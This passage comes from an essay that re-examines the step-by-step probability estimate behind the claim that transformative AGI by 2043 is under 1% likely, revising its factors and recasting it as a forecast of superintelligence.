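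The five derailment factors also depend on the completion date, and the authors chose theirs for a success that comes late, when even a short war could push it past 2043. If the technology would otherwise be ready by 2035, the work could survive an eight-year delay. A forecaster who raises the technical factors because AI is arriving sooner should therefore raise the derailment factors too, perhaps from 38% to 60% overall. (One commenter made a similar argument about depressions: investors in a slump would be slow to abandon a technology that was visibly close to AGI, so perhaps one in ten severe depressions would derail the work, compared with the authors' one in two. That alone would raise the depression factor from 95% to 99%.)

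### How far the product moves

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" invites readers to substitute their own numbers and predicts that they will find it difficult to get above 10%. The table applies the changes suggested above one after another.

| Change, added to those above it | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 0.4% |
| Running costs from 16% to 50% | 1.2% |
| Fast learning from 40% to 60% | 1.9% |
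| Algorithms from 60% to 90% | 2.8% |
| Robots from 60% to 70%, chips and power from 46% to 60% | 4.3% |
| Avoiding every derailment from 38% to 60% | 6.8% |

Making the running-cost target certain would raise the original estimate only to 2.5%, and making any other single step certain would leave it at 1% or below. Together, the moderate revisions multiply the forecast by 17 but still leave it under 10%, as the authors predicted. A more optimistic reader who gave the five technical steps 95%, 80%, 70%, 80% and 80% would reach 20%.

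Merging steps is a good way to choose between such sets of numbers. In the original, the last two technical steps multiply to 28%. So even if AI could learn and do nearly any job for under $25 an hour, the original implies a 72% chance that people would fail to supply enough robots, chips and power by 2043. That is believable if such AI arrives in 2041 but hard to believe if it arrives in 2032. The revised figures, 70% and 60%, imply a 58% chance of failure, which may still be too pessimistic for anyone who expects AGI within ten years.

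### Changing the event to superintelligence

Most of the steps change when the event is the existence of superintelligence, as this table shows.

| Step | If the event is superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | Remains, with a higher bar: AI has to be much better than the best humans |
| Fast learning | Remains for cognitive tasks, but not for physical ones |
| Running costs under $25 an hour | Drops out, provided somebody can afford to train and run one system |
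| Robots | Drops out |
| Massive growth in chips and power | Mostly drops out, since one project needs far less than a whole economy |
| Derailments | Remain, though they have less time to happen if no mass deployment has to follow |

Removing the price limit nearly closes the gap that produced the 16%, even before chips or software improve. A project with $10 billion a year can spend about $1.1 million an hour, or 46,000 times the $25 limit. At 2023 prices, that buys around 5 × 10²⁰ operations a second, which is within the paper's range for a human brain. One brain's worth of computation would not make a superintelligence, however.

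Keeping only the original figures for algorithms, fast learning and derailments gives 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.38, or about 9%. The forecast also needs a new step, from AI that can learn nearly any human task to AI that is much better than the best humans. At 75% for that step, the result is about 7%. Changing the event therefore makes the forecast about 17 times as high, even with the 2023 figures for algorithms, learning and derailment unchanged. The revised figures give 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.75, or 24%. These are rough conversions, because the original derailment figures were chosen for a different event, which was expected to arrive late if at all.

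The computing power needed for training could restore some of the difficulty removed from the estimate. In the discussion, Sanders considered that an early AGI might take between 3 × 10³⁰ and 3 × 10³⁵ operations to train. A million of the future chips imagined in the paper could do the lower amount in about a year, which is a plausible project for a rich company or a government. The upper amount would take 95 billion chips in the same time. Companies almost certainly trained the models behind the mathematical proofs of 2026 with much less than even the lower amount, so a forecaster who wants to count computing power as a serious obstacle again has to explain why the remaining abilities would need so much more.
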